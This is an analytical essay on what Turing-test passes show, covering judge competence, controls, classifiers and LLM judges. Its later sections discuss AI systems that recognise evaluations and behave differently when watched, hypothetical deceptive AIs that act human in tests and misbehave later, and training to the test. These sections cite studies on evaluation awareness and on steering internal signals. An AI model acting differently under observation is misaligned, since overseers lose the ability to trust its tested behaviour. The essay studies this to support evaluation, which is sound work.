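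ELIZA's score also gives an estimate of how many verdicts were guesses. It won 11 of its 60 rounds with the undergraduates. Suppose that attentive judges always catch ELIZA, while the others guess and so pick it half the time. The 11 wins would then be half of the guesses, so judges would have guessed in 22 of the 60 rounds, or about 37%. The same calculation gives 55% for the Prolific workers in the short games and 34% in the long ones. These figures are rough. With only 60 rounds, the undergraduates' share could be anywhere from about 21% to 60%.

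Guesses pull every win rate towards 50%, so win rates understate how well attentive judges can tell the difference. If 37% of the verdicts on LLaMa were guesses too, its win rate of 45% would mean that attentive undergraduates were right about 57% of the time, slightly more than the 55% for all undergraduates. But if LLaMa's true win rate was 36%, at the bottom of the interval, attentive undergraduates would be right about 72% of the time.

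The assumption that attentive judges always catch ELIZA is probably wrong. Some judges had reasons for picking it as the human. One said that it was sarcastic, and another doubted that an AI would be so rude. They were paying attention, but they expected a modern chatbot, and ELIZA didn't behave like one. If some of ELIZA's wins came from such mistakes, fewer of the verdicts were guesses than the assumption implies.

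A more serious limit of ELIZA as a control is that it is easy to catch. Judges who notice that a 1960s program keeps turning their statements into questions may still miss subtler signs of a machine.

In Jones and Bergen's own study, for example, LLaMa without the persona won only 26% of its rounds with the undergraduates, so they could tell it from a person. The Prolific workers, who had also recognized ELIZA as a machine, judged this LLaMa to be the human 47% of the time, which isn't significantly below chance. If Jones and Bergen had recruited only from Prolific, this version of LLaMa would have passed, and the ELIZA control wouldn't have revealed a problem. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two groups had different human witnesses and slightly different prompts, but it suggests that the Prolific judges were missing something that other people could see.

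Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues found a similar gap with a more unusual task in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*. They showed people recordings of eye movements across a picture and asked whether a human or a machine had produced them. To check the judges, they included some crude fakes, in which the gaze stayed on one random spot, and the judges spotted 82% of these. But when they laid identical eye movements over different pictures, the judges scored 50%. If the test had used only the crude fakes, the judges would have seemed good at the task.

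### Reversing the verdicts

GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% can be interpreted without a control because it is far from 50% and the sample is large. The judges were right in only 27% of rounds, so reversing every verdict would have identified the machine 73% of the time. GPT-4.5's score is 23 points above chance and ELIZA's is 27 points below, so by a two-sided definition of indistinguishability, GPT-4.5 fails almost as clearly as ELIZA.

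Jones and Bergen answer this objection by arguing that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed as witnesses, judges might well prefer one because of their personality or the way they write. Nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. A machine could likewise be better than most people at seeming human, as it might be at writing poetry.

That is true, but it changes the claim. If judges pick one charming witness 73% of the time, they can tell him from other people, even though he is human. GPT-4.5 might similarly be distinguishable from people in general while falling within the range of what individual people do. To measure that range, an organiser could run rounds with two human witnesses and see how many people win 73% of the time. Each person would have to play many rounds, because a witness facing equally convincing opponents will win at least three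 of four rounds about 31% of the time by luck.

If judges learned the answer after each round, they might start to distrust the witness who seemed more human, and GPT-4.5's win rate could then fall without any change in the model.

### What the judges asked

In the five-minute games, judges made small talk in 61% of rounds and asked about opinions, feelings, humour and experiences in 50%. They asked whether the witness was human in 19%. Only 12% of rounds included questions about knowledge or reasoning, although Turing's examples included arithmetic and chess.

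Judges did worst when they asked popular questions about the weather or human experiences, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about these topics. They did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a language model abandon its instructions. Few people tried either, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may have been better judges anyway.

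The win rates come from tests in which the judges were mostly untrained people who mostly chatted. Other judges might do better, but it isn't obvious how to find them. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and age, education, knowledge of language models or use of chatbots. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who were better than other people at recognising machine answers but no better at recognising human ones. Training with feedback produced improvements too small to be statistically significant.

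Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can't win through superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half the people it competes with. This is true only if judges rely on more than superficial features. A judge who decides by writing style will choose the witness whose style seems more human, even if it's the machine. Style was the most common kind of reason judges gave for their verdicts, in 27% of cases, and included details such as a typo or an informal phrase.

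### Models that judges caught

In other experiments, people have spotted language models easily. Jones and Bergen cite two studies from 2025, one by Temtsin and colleagues and one by Restrepo Echavarría, *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing test*. Both used the three-party game with older models, and judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues ran a live test in which the judge questioned one person and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for up to 20 exchanges. The judges were right every time, even when the researchers asked the human witnesses to imitate a machine. GPT-3.5 sometimes revealed that it was a machine by refusing a question about politics or violence on the ground that it was an AI program. It could also discuss technical chemistry and physics that most people find difficult, and its replies differed from people's in length and timing.

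When the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with a LLaMa model whose safeguards they had disabled, the judges no longer told the human from the AI every time. Over 188 rounds, the 28 judges became more accurate as the conversation got longer.

The same study had also tried a test in which judges only read finished conversations. They recognised 66% of the human speakers and 47% of the machines, an average of about 57%. GPT-3.5 was one of the better imitators in that test, yet it never fooled anyone who could question it. Part of the difference may be that the written conversations were about set topics such as films and sport, and neither speaker was trying to expose the other. The judges who read them also couldn't ask questions that might have revealed which speakers were machines.

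These results don't contradict Jones and Bergen's. A model's score depends on its instructions as well as its abilities, and GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when it was given the persona. In Jones and Bergen's earlier two-party test, judges accepted GPT-4o with a persona as human 77% of the time. In the three-party game, without a persona, it won 21% of the time. Both the format and the prompt had changed, so these results don't show how much each contributed to the difference. A failure therefore shows that judges could identify the model as the experimenters had set it up, but it might have passed with a different prompt.

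*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players of the online game "Human or Not?" correctly judged whether their partner was a human or a bot 68% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. About 1.5 million people played, and the game produced more than 10 million conversations in its first month, enough to measure these rates very precisely. But the chats lasted two minutes and messages had to be short, so the results are weak evidence of how well the same people could do with more time.

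### Trained classifiers

A program can sometimes find differences that people miss. Zhang and colleagues collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks, such as captioning a photograph or giving the first word that another word brings to mind. They then asked 1,916 people to identify the machines' answers, and trained simple programs called classifiers on labelled examples to do the same.

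People recognised 67% of the human captions and 46% of the machine ones, an average of about 57%. The classifier recognised 72% of the human captions and 83% of the machine ones, an average of about 78%, without seeing the photographs. By the formula given earlier, the people's scores imply that the total variation distance between human and machine captions is at least 0.13, while the classifier's scores imply that it is at least 0.55. The captions were just as different when people judged them, so people missed most of the difference.

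The gap was even wider for word associations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?*, a summary of the study, reports that the classifier recognised 91% of the machine answers and people recognised 47%.

People and classifiers also disagreed about which machine was the best imitator. People found the chatbot Blenderbot the hardest to detect. When it was talking to another machine, they judged it to be human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they judged real people to be human when two of them were talking to each other. For the classifier, which saw only one sentence at a time, Blenderbot was the easiest machine to detect. Any ranking of these machines by how human they are must therefore specify who is judging.

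The comparison favoured the classifiers in one respect, because they had been trained on thousands of labelled answers and the people had seen none. Zhang and colleagues therefore retrained the classifiers on as few examples as they had given people in the feedback experiment. People then did better on captions, the classifiers did better on word associations, and they were about equal on conversations. The researchers also tested the fully trained classifiers on output from models that were not in the training data. The classifiers still beat people on captions and word associations, but did slightly worse on conversations.

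So the classifiers' advantage comes partly from practice, and some of it disappears when a new model arrives. But the classifiers still found a difference, so the claim that the machines were indistinguishable from people is still false. The difference may not matter, since a classifier might be picking up a harmless preference for certain words.

### Language models as judges

The newest model in Jones and Bergen's games was GPT-5. Mitropolsky and colleagues used more recent models, most of them released between December 2025 and early March 2026. Nine models took turns as imitator and judge in 2,160 rounds. They imitated one another instead of people, so the results don't directly measure whether a model can pass as human, but they clearly show how much the outcome depends on the judge.

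A model that is good at imitation isn't necessarily good at spotting it. GPT-5.4, from OpenAI, was the best imitator and fooled the other models in 91% of rounds, but it was right only 55% of the time as a judge. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 81% of the time.

In some rounds, Mitropolsky and colleagues limited the number of turns. When Gemini imitated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude was the judge, Claude succeeded 40% of the time with one turn and 90% with three or more. With the roles swapped, Gemini's success rate rose from 20% with one turn to between 70% and 80% with three to five. But when Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, was the judge, Gemini's imitations fooled it nearly every time, regardless of the number of turns.

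This affects how we should read Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, in which they found no link between the number of messages and the judges' accuracy for any of the machines. There may have been no further signs to find in LLaMa and GPT-5, or the judges, like Ministral, may not have known how to use more messages. ELIZA certainly had more signs to find, and extra messages didn't help with ELIZA either, although most judges had probably caught it early.

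Di Maio and colleagues had people and language models judge each other in group chats. Four participants talked for three minutes, and then each said which of the others were human. The 17 people scored 72%. The models, all small ones that anyone can download, scored 47% because they called too many participants human. There were many stylistic clues, since the models' messages averaged more than three times the length of people's and contained about half as many spelling mistakes.

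Di Maio and colleagues give 12.5% as the score for guessing, far below the 72%. They count an answer as correct only if it names every human in the room and nobody else, which leaves one right answer out of eight. But they also report that judges identified 66% of the humans, and that only half of the participants judges named as human were human. If the 72% and these two figures all describe the same individual labels, judges wrongly called as many machines human as they correctly identified humans. A judge who called everybody a machine would then also have scored 72%.

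The human judges still did much better than a judge who always answered "machine" and so never identified a human. On the same assumption, they said "human" to 66% of the humans and about 25% of the machines, so they would be right about 70% of the time in a test with equal numbers of each. An accuracy figure means little without the proportion of witnesses who were human and the score of a judge who always gave the same answer.

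### What a pass has to come with

The organiser needs more than a single easy control to make a win rate near 50% informative. She could test a series of controls, from obvious to subtle, under the same conditions as the machine. The first could be ELIZA, the second a language model without a persona, and the third a real person who secretly follows one odd rule, such as never asking a question back.

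Suppose the judges pick out ELIZA 85% of the time, the plain language model 70%, the person whose odd rule is never to ask questions 58%, and the new machine only 51%. With about 900 rounds for each, the organiser could reasonably say that the new machine is harder for these judges to tell from an ordinary person than the person with the rule is. She could claim much less if the judges had also picked out the person with the rule only 50% of the time.

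The experimenter has to choose her tolerance before the games begin, and publish the number of rounds and the confidence interval along with the win rate. Otherwise almost any model can pass a small experiment. She should also publish the prompts, because the same model can pass with one prompt and fail with another.

Jones and Bergen published the full transcripts of their games, so other people can check what the judges asked or train a classifier to look for differences the judges missed. A classifier that finds no differences needs its own controls, for the same reason the human judges did.

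Controls of this kind provide evidence that the judges were competent, which answers the objection that a pass merely assumes it. But the evidence covers only differences like the ones in the controls. Judges who notice when a witness never asks a question might still miss a coded message hidden in a drawing of a cat.

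## Whether a pass predicts behaviour outside the test

Even with ideal judges, a pass shows only how the machine behaves under questioning. A hospital or bank that plans to use the machine needs to know how it will behave on the job, and the machine may be able to tell the job from a test and behave differently.

### The exchange under the strong-form post

The discussion under *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* began with a critic's objection that an AI smarter than people would realise it was being tested, act as the testers wanted, and do what it liked later. It could reason this way whether its goals were humanlike or alien. The critic also doubted that anyone could build a test that a clever AI would mistake for the real world if it could explore freely for a long time.

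Roko called this irrelevant, because the copy only has to do whatever the original would do. If the original would humour the testers, the copy should too. The critic replied that an AI trained with something like today's methods might stop acting human when nobody was looking. Roko answered that such an AI would have failed the test, because "you successfully distinguished it from a human". Roko concluded that the critic must believe that no AI could pass, or at least that no method would ever produce one that did.

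The critic answered with the example of a bank teller who passes the screening and then robs the bank. The critic then supposes that the bank advertises the job both at a community college and on a private forum for con artists who are brilliant actors. The con artists will pose as students, so the screening hardly matters, and the bank would do better not to attract them. The con artists represent AIs that hide their strength, which a powerful enough training method might produce.

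Roko defended the strong form as a mathematical property that an AI has or lacks, not a procedure that anyone carries out. One reader thought it amounted to "aligned AI = aligned AI". Roko replied that the concept is useful because history shows what happens when millions of humans live together.

### A definition and a check

Roko and the critic are each right about a different criterion. An AI that meets a criterion covering all circumstances will act like its human in the bank as well as in the test, but nobody can check in advance that it meets this criterion. An organiser can check a criterion that covers only the test sessions, but meeting it implies little about behaviour in the bank. Someone arguing for safety can seem to avoid this dilemma by using the narrow criterion to claim that a system has passed and the wide one to infer how it will behave.

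The complaint about "aligned AI = aligned AI" goes a little too far. Under the wide criterion, a passing AI acts like its human by definition, but whether that is safe depends on the human, and history is real evidence about humans. The step the bank cares about, from "it passes" to "it will act like a human at work", is the empty one, because the criterion already assumes it.

Roko's comparison with a building's centre of mass doesn't quite fit, because an engineer can calculate the centre of mass from the plans and the weight of the materials, and the building won't change when she leaves. Solubility may be a closer comparison. A lump of sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in water, and we know this because other lumps have dissolved and because chemists understand its structure.

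Software has an advantage here because copies of a program are identical, unlike human tellers. A bank could put a thousand copies of a machine teller through a thousand temptations. The results would carry over to real work if the temptations were like the real ones and the copies couldn't tell they were being tested, but both conditions are hard to meet.

### What clean games can rule out

Start with the easier case of a machine that isn't hiding anything and simply goes wrong now and then. An organiser runs n games, drawn at random from the situations the machine will meet, and nothing alarming happens in any of them. If the machine's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the record rules out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving

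(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments had 1,023 rounds. If one machine had played them all without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 3/1,023, or 0.3%. A machine that fails in 0.2% of conversations would still have a 13% chance of getting through that many rounds without a failure, and would fail 2,000 times a day if it then held a million daily conversations. Ruling out failure rates above one in a million with the same confidence would take 3 million rounds without a failure, which would last more than 28 years if played one after another. Copies of the software can play at the same time, so this isn't unrealistic, but somebody still has to recognise a failure in the transcripts.

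The harder problem is that the limit applies only to situations like the ones in the games. If a machine misbehaves only when it controls a payment system, and it never controls one in the games, then n is zero for that situation, no matter how many games of small talk are added.

A more general limit uses the total variation distance between what the machine meets in tests and what it meets at work. For any behaviour,

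rate at work ≤ rate in tests + total variation distance.

This is the same formula as for the best possible judge, except that the machine is now the judge, distinguishing tests from work instead of machines from people. Its conduct in tests must carry over to work if it can't tell the two apart at all, but good conduct in tests puts almost no limit on what it does at work if it can tell them apart easily.

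### Models that recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published evidence that models recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, and this awareness made them less likely to act covertly.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) lists several similar cases that other developers and testers had noticed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of Apollo's test runs for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of a later model, Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment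 because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

Li and colleagues measured how well models can spot a test when asked. They had 12 models classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors.

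A score of A implies a total variation distance of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)), which is 0.53 when A is 0.89. At that distance, a model that never misbehaves in tests could misbehave in half of its real work without violating the limit above. This is only a rough guide, because the transcripts include the models' own replies, and the tests differ from everyday requests in subject as well as purpose.

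The scores measure whether a model can spot a test when asked, but a model with this ability may never consider the possibility otherwise. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, assuming that the models answer honestly. The answers also depend on the question. GPT-5.4 read transcripts from GDPval, the benchmark of professional tasks, and classified almost none of them as tests when asked about the motive behind the request, but about nine in ten when asked where the transcripts came from.

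*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring what models do about it. It is a game in which an AI agent can run over animals or give something up to avoid them. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet that it was in an evaluation and that they were recording its actions, the share of animals it killed fell from 19% to 10%. The smaller Claude Haiku didn't change significantly. The effect was far larger when the researchers also told the models that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, and both then killed fewer than 1%.

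Models don't always behave better when they think they are in a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, sent 200 harmful requests to 35 open-weight models and varied how the prompt described the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of requests when the prompt was plain, 13.2% when it mentioned a grader, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. If a model treats a test as a harmless exercise, it may look more dangerous than it would be in real use.

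Some apparent recognition of tests is also just a reaction to format. A 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, tested by Nayan and colleagues, scored 0.676 at telling tests from real use, but only 0.508, about the same as guessing, when test questions and real requests each came in both formats. This result may not be reassuring about larger models, because *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that, among models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, reasoning about the evaluation itself increases markedly towards 12 billion.

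In the imitation game, the machine doesn't need to detect that it is being tested, because its prompt tells it to convince a judge that it is human. GPT-4.5's human manner in Jones and Bergen's games came largely from its persona prompt, so a developer who deploys it with different instructions has little reason to expect the same manner.

### The simplest model that fits

A reader pointed out that nobody could guarantee how long a copy would keep behaving like the person it copied. Roko agreed, but still relied on choosing the smallest model that mimics that person. Roko answered a similar worry about unfamiliar situations by arguing that a learner with enough data and a preference for simplicity should arrive at the function the human brain computes, and would then give human answers to unfamiliar questions too.

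Favouring simpler programs works well against arbitrary additions. For example, one program might copy a person, and a second might be identical except for a rule to start stealing in 2030. If the rule takes 30 extra bits, and each extra bit halves a program's starting probability, the second program starts out about a billion times less likely than the first. Both fit the training data equally well, so the first remains that much more likely after training.

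But a deceptive AI could be a general problem-solver with a simple goal of its own, rather than a copy of a human with a rule added. It could work out during training that acting human serves that goal. If describing this system takes fewer bits than describing one person's brain, with its memories and habits, a preference for simplicity favours the deceptive AI. Nobody knows which description is shorter, and training data can't distinguish the two if both predict the same behaviour in training.

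In practice, developers choose the size of a neural network and then adjust the network until it predicts well, rather than searching for the smallest model that fits. Keeping the network small would limit what it could store, but a network too small to hold a deceiver might also be too small to hold the person.

Roko also argued that a copy couldn't become superintelligent later and drift away from human norms, because its training would be over. That is true if nobody trains the network further, but a deceiver that was already capable enough would only have to wait for an opportunity.

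### An imitator that keeps asking

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) avoids the dilemma by never ending the test. Its imitator acts in the world from the beginning and asks the human whenever it is unsure what she would do. Earlier mathematical work had mostly assumed tasks that restart, like a driving simulator that provides a new car after every crash. Even when tasks restart, small errors can compound, because a mistake takes the imitator into situations the human never encountered. If the imitator errs at a rate ε in the situations she does encounter, one simple upper bound on how much worse it does than her over T steps grows with T²ε.

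Their imitator keeps a list of possible models of the human, each with a probability that it updates whenever it sees her act. At each step it selects the leading models, which are those whose probability is not too far below that of the models ranked above them, with the cutoff set by a parameter α. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives that action, and asks the human with the remaining probability.

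Suppose an imitator has two leading models of a loan officer. One gives a 70% probability that she will approve an application, and the other gives 50%. The imitator approves 50% of the time, refuses 30% of the time and asks her the remaining 20%. It asks less often as the models come to agree.

Suppose one leading model predicts the officer perfectly until the imitator gets access to the vault, and then predicts that she will empty it. The true model of her is also on the list and gives this a probability of zero. The imitator uses the lowest probability on the list, so it won't empty the vault and may ask her instead. If it does, it sees what she really does, and the treacherous model drops off the list. No test before the imitator had access to the vault would have caught that model, but it does no damage as long as the true model is on the list.

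The true model is always among the leaders with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting probability. While it is, no action of the imitator's is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the officer were choosing, where θ is the chance of asking at that step. The imitator therefore never does anything that she would have no chance of doing. The asking also dies down, because the expected total of θ³ over all steps is at most

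s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions.

In a toy example, Cohen and colleagues had the imitator, which had about half a million models to choose from, recommend restaurants to a travel agency's fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. The theorem guarantees far less than this. If all the models started out equally likely, s would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator could have asked for help at every step without contradicting the theorem.

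The guarantee about unlikely events is also weak. Cohen and colleagues prove that if something is unlikely enough when the human acts, it stays unlikely when the imitator does. But their upper bound on the imitator's probability over t steps is below 100% only if the human's probability is less than e^(−(t²s)^(1/3)). Even in a very favourable case, with two possible actions, a starting probability of one half for the true model, α = 0.005 and 1,000 steps, the human's probability must be below about 1 in 10⁴²⁸⁰⁰. In effect, the theorem covers only things that the human would never do, and gives no useful bound for things she would do once in a million years.

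All of this assumes that the true model is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings. If it isn't, the leading models might all make the same mistake, and the imitator would detect no disagreement and so wouldn't ask the human. Choosing α well also requires estimating w. The guarantee about unlikely events holds only if the world responds to an action in the same way whether the human or the imitator chose it. That condition would fail if, for example, voters rioted on learning that their president was a copy. The human also has to stay available, although the imitator asks her less and less often.

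Developers of today's language models train a single network, not a ranked list of models of one person, and they don't usually keep such a person on call. The theorem shows that there can be grounds other than a pass for trusting an imitator, but it gives no grounds for trusting a system built in another way.

### Evidence from training and from the inside

Roko wrote that once a clone behaves indistinguishably from its human, "It doesn't matter what is going on inside." That is correct for the definition, but for someone who has only seen the clone in tests, its internal workings may be the best evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, just as we can use chemistry to predict that sugar will dissolve before anyone puts it in water. Block's objection about internal processing is also stronger for prediction than it was for measurement, because two systems that have given the same replies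 so far may give different ones later.

Heidari and colleagues gave six open models pairs of prompts that differed in whether they announced a real user or an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in each model's internal activity. At each model's best layer, this average difference separated test questions from everyday requests with an AUROC above 0.7.

The models rarely mentioned the distinction. When another AI scored 3,000 replies from each model for signs that the model knew it was being tested, it gave at least 93.9% of them a zero. The internal signal and the written remarks were only weakly related, with correlations no higher than 0.19. A model's silence about being tested is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. The internal signal doesn't prove that it has noticed either, because the signal could reflect differences in subject and style between test questions and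 everyday requests.

Knowing how developers trained a system can also help. For two of the six models, Heidari and colleagues could examine versions from successive stages of training. The signal was present once the networks had learned to predict text, became stronger when developers trained them on examples of good answers, and then changed little. A tester who knows this would expect a model to distinguish tests from real use to some extent, even without special training about tests.

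Testers can also adjust a model's internal signal for being in a test, which changed models' safety-related behaviour in several studies that Li and colleagues cite. If a model refuses harmful requests in an ordinary test but complies when testers push the signal towards "real user", the ordinary test overstated its safety. This method doesn't require a convincing fake world, which the critic of Roko's post thought impossible. But Heidari and colleagues found that pushing too hard can degrade a model's output, and one model sometimes returned nothing.

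None of these methods gives a regulator a single figure to rely on. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of test awareness, including how well models detect tests, how much their behaviour shifts and what their internals contain. Only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant, so a model could do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Training to the test

How much a pass is worth as evidence depends on how likely the machine would have been to pass if it weren't really like a human outside the test. By Bayes' rule,

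odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass if human-like) / P(pass if not),

where "human-like" means that the machine acts like a human outside the test as well.

Someone might build a machine for a purpose other than passing the test and find that it passes. If a machine that really is human-like would pass 90% of the time, and one that isn't would pass 1% of the time, the pass multiplies the odds that this machine is human-like by 90. A 10% probability before the test would rise to 91%.

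Now suppose developers train a machine until it passes. It will pass whether or not it is human-like elsewhere, because otherwise they would have kept training it. The probability of a pass is close to 1 in both cases, so the pass multiplies the odds by about 1, and the 10% stays at about 10%. The machine may give the same answers as the first one, but they are much weaker evidence. The con artists in the critic's example weaken the bank's screening in the same way, because they have practised seeming honest.

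Training on human behaviour can still make a machine more human-like. Cohen and Hutter's argument that training should remove a scheming component is a reason to think so. But then confidence that the machine is human-like comes from knowing how the training works, and passing the test adds little.

Developers can preserve some of the test's value by holding back situations that they never train on. A machine that has only learned to seem human in small talk might then give itself away when a judge asks it to settle a quarrel or offers it a bribe. But the held-back situations lose their value if developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose a held-back test catches a fault 95% of the time, and a company makes 20 versions that all have the fault. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes and the company releases it.

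## Which humans set the standard

Anyone who tests whether a machine behaves like a human has to choose which people to compare it with. Jones and Bergen used psychology students in San Diego and participants paid through Prolific, and other people might have produced different results. Some critics go further and ask whether "human" in such a test means anything beyond what the judges recognise as human.

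### Normal people, as judges see them

In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) argues that the imitation game measures normal human behaviour, which is much narrower than human behaviour. Somebody who can recite a thousand digits of pi is human, but a judge would probably take them for a machine. Hayes and Ford raised the puzzle that the judge has to call one player a machine, so if both were people, one would still lose, and half of humanity would fail a test of being human. The puzzle disappears if the judge is only choosing the player who seems more normal.

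What seems normal depends on who is judging. Kabbach describes a programmers' forum where one user wanted to catch machines with a casual remark about September 11th, assuming any human would understand it. Another replied that about 70% of people on Earth wouldn't get the reference, and that 30% wouldn't get it even in their own language.

Kabbach thinks averaging is supposed to deal with this, and reads Turing's "average interrogator" mainly as the combined verdict of many judges. The method goes back to Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century Belgian astronomer. Astronomers knew that each measurement of a star contained some error, so they took many measurements and used the average. Quetelet did the same with people, treating their differences as errors around a true average.

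But averaging only removes errors that point in different directions. If most judges believe real people make typos and machines don't, a thousand judges will be as wrong as ten. There may also be no true normal person for the average judgment to approach, the way averaged measurements of a star approach its true position.

The human witnesses make the standard even less natural because they are trying to win. A witness who knows a lot about Shakespeare may hide it. Kabbach quotes Warwick and Shah, who have run practical Turing tests, advising human witnesses not to show that they know a lot. A machine therefore competes with people who are acting the way they think a judge expects people to act. Their behavior in the test is a poor guide to how they would behave as nurses or bank tellers.

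Judges and witnesses also need a shared culture. If the judges can't read English and both witnesses write only in English, the judges will guess, so any machine will pass, even one that types nonsense. Kabbach points out that we could blame the witnesses for knowing only English as much as the judges for not knowing it. Judges may raise any subject, and smaller mismatches can arise over any of them, such as school exams or cricket. Kabbach concludes that a test can't be both completely open-ended and reliably meaningful.

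That seems right, although positive controls would expose the worst cases. For example, judges who can't read English would also fail to identify ELIZA as a machine. A judge who mistakes an unfamiliar sense of humour for a sign of a machine is harder to detect, because she may do well on every control.

### French's subcognitive questions

*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) describes a way to give "human" a meaning that doesn't depend on a judge's impressions. Before the test, the judge polls a sample of people from the same culture as the human witness. She then asks both witnesses the poll questions and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average.

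French recommends "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations that people form without noticing. The judge might ask the candidate to rate "Flugly" from 0 to 10 as a child's name for a teddy bear, and then as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most people would find it absurd for the film star but quite plausible for the bear, perhaps because it reminds them of "snugly" and "cuddly". She might also ask how good dry leaves are as a hiding place. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but people who have played in a pile of them know the answer. French thought that a machine could match people's ratings only if it had experienced the world as we have.

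French accepts that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but thinks the test checks for "culturally-oriented human intelligence" and would reject other kinds. He imagines islanders whose only flying animals are seagulls. They certify a machine as able to fly only if nobody can tell it from a seagull on radar. Jets and bats would fail, and perhaps even seagulls from other islands. French thinks banning subcognitive questions wouldn't help, because any broad set of questions will include some. A person whose eyes were on their knees would have different associations with crawling and long trousers, so a judge could identify them from text alone, even though eye position has nothing to do with intelligence.

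Turney (2001) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a computer without a body could find suitable answers in the statistics of a very large collection of text. His program searched 350 million web pages for words that occurred together. A rebuttal, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reported that the program failed on even simple subcognitive questions because it couldn't account for context or how the words were related. Language models do much more with text than count which words occur together, so the program's failure doesn't show that they would fail too.

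The word-association task that Zhang and colleagues ran is close to what French had in mind. Their classifier's success shows that the machines' associations differed from people's, as French would have predicted. But judges who relied on their own sense of what a person would say mostly missed the difference, which supports French's advice to poll people first.

But his scoring rule has a flaw. Suppose people's ratings typically differ from the average by about 2 points. A machine that always rates within 1 point of the average will be closer to it than almost any real person, and over fifty questions the judge will nearly always pick the machine as the human. She could avoid this by checking whether each witness differs from the average about as much as people usually do.

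So "human" can be defined without relying on what judges recognise. Researchers can record how a sample of people answer and measure how far a machine's answers differ. But the result applies only to that sample, so a poll in Leeds doesn't show how people in Lagos would rate dry leaves.

### Intelligence, colour and water

In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), Proudfoot gives the judge's reaction a more fundamental role. She starts from Turing's remark that intelligence is an "emotional concept", which she takes to mean that a thing's intelligence consists partly in how we respond to it. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent, and colour is a common example. On one theory, a tomato is red because it looks red to normal people in normal light. On Proudfoot's reading, Turing held that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an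 average judge in an unrestricted imitation game.

She denies that this makes intelligence a matter of taste or public opinion. Turing hid the machine, paired it with a person and excluded experts on machines, which she sees as ways to keep individual biases out of the verdict. In *Turing's Three Senses of 'Emotional'*, she adds that the thing's own qualities also help determine whether it is intelligent.

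The theory may still sound circular, because it explains being red in terms of looking red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on colour describes the worry that if being red is being disposed to look red, then looking red is looking disposed to look red, and so on without end.

Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, think the circle is harmless in a claim about what red is, and harmful only in a definition for someone who doesn't already know what red is, since that person won't understand "looks red" either. The claim isn't trivial, because the matching claim about shape, that being square is being disposed to look square, is usually considered false. The regress also doesn't require anyone to see an endless series of things. If the theory is true, the longer descriptions all refer to the same property, so a person who sees that a fire engine is red has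 already seen it. Byrne and Hilbert reject the usual arguments for the theory, but not because of the circle.

Wheeler (2020) mentions a worse kind of circularity in *Deceptive Appearances*, in a reply to Proudfoot. Suppose someone says that red things look red to the right observers, and that the right observers are whichever ones see red things correctly. This can't be false, but it tells us nothing. The organiser of a Turing test would make the same mistake if she counted only the judges who had caught the machine, after seeing the results. Turing avoided this by describing the judges in advance.

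Whoever runs the test has to justify the choice of judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, competent observers differ so widely in how they see colour that it is hard to pick out the normal ones except arbitrarily. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen therefore holds that a thing is red only for a certain observer in certain circumstances. Similarly, a machine is indistinguishable from a human only for a stated judge under stated limits.

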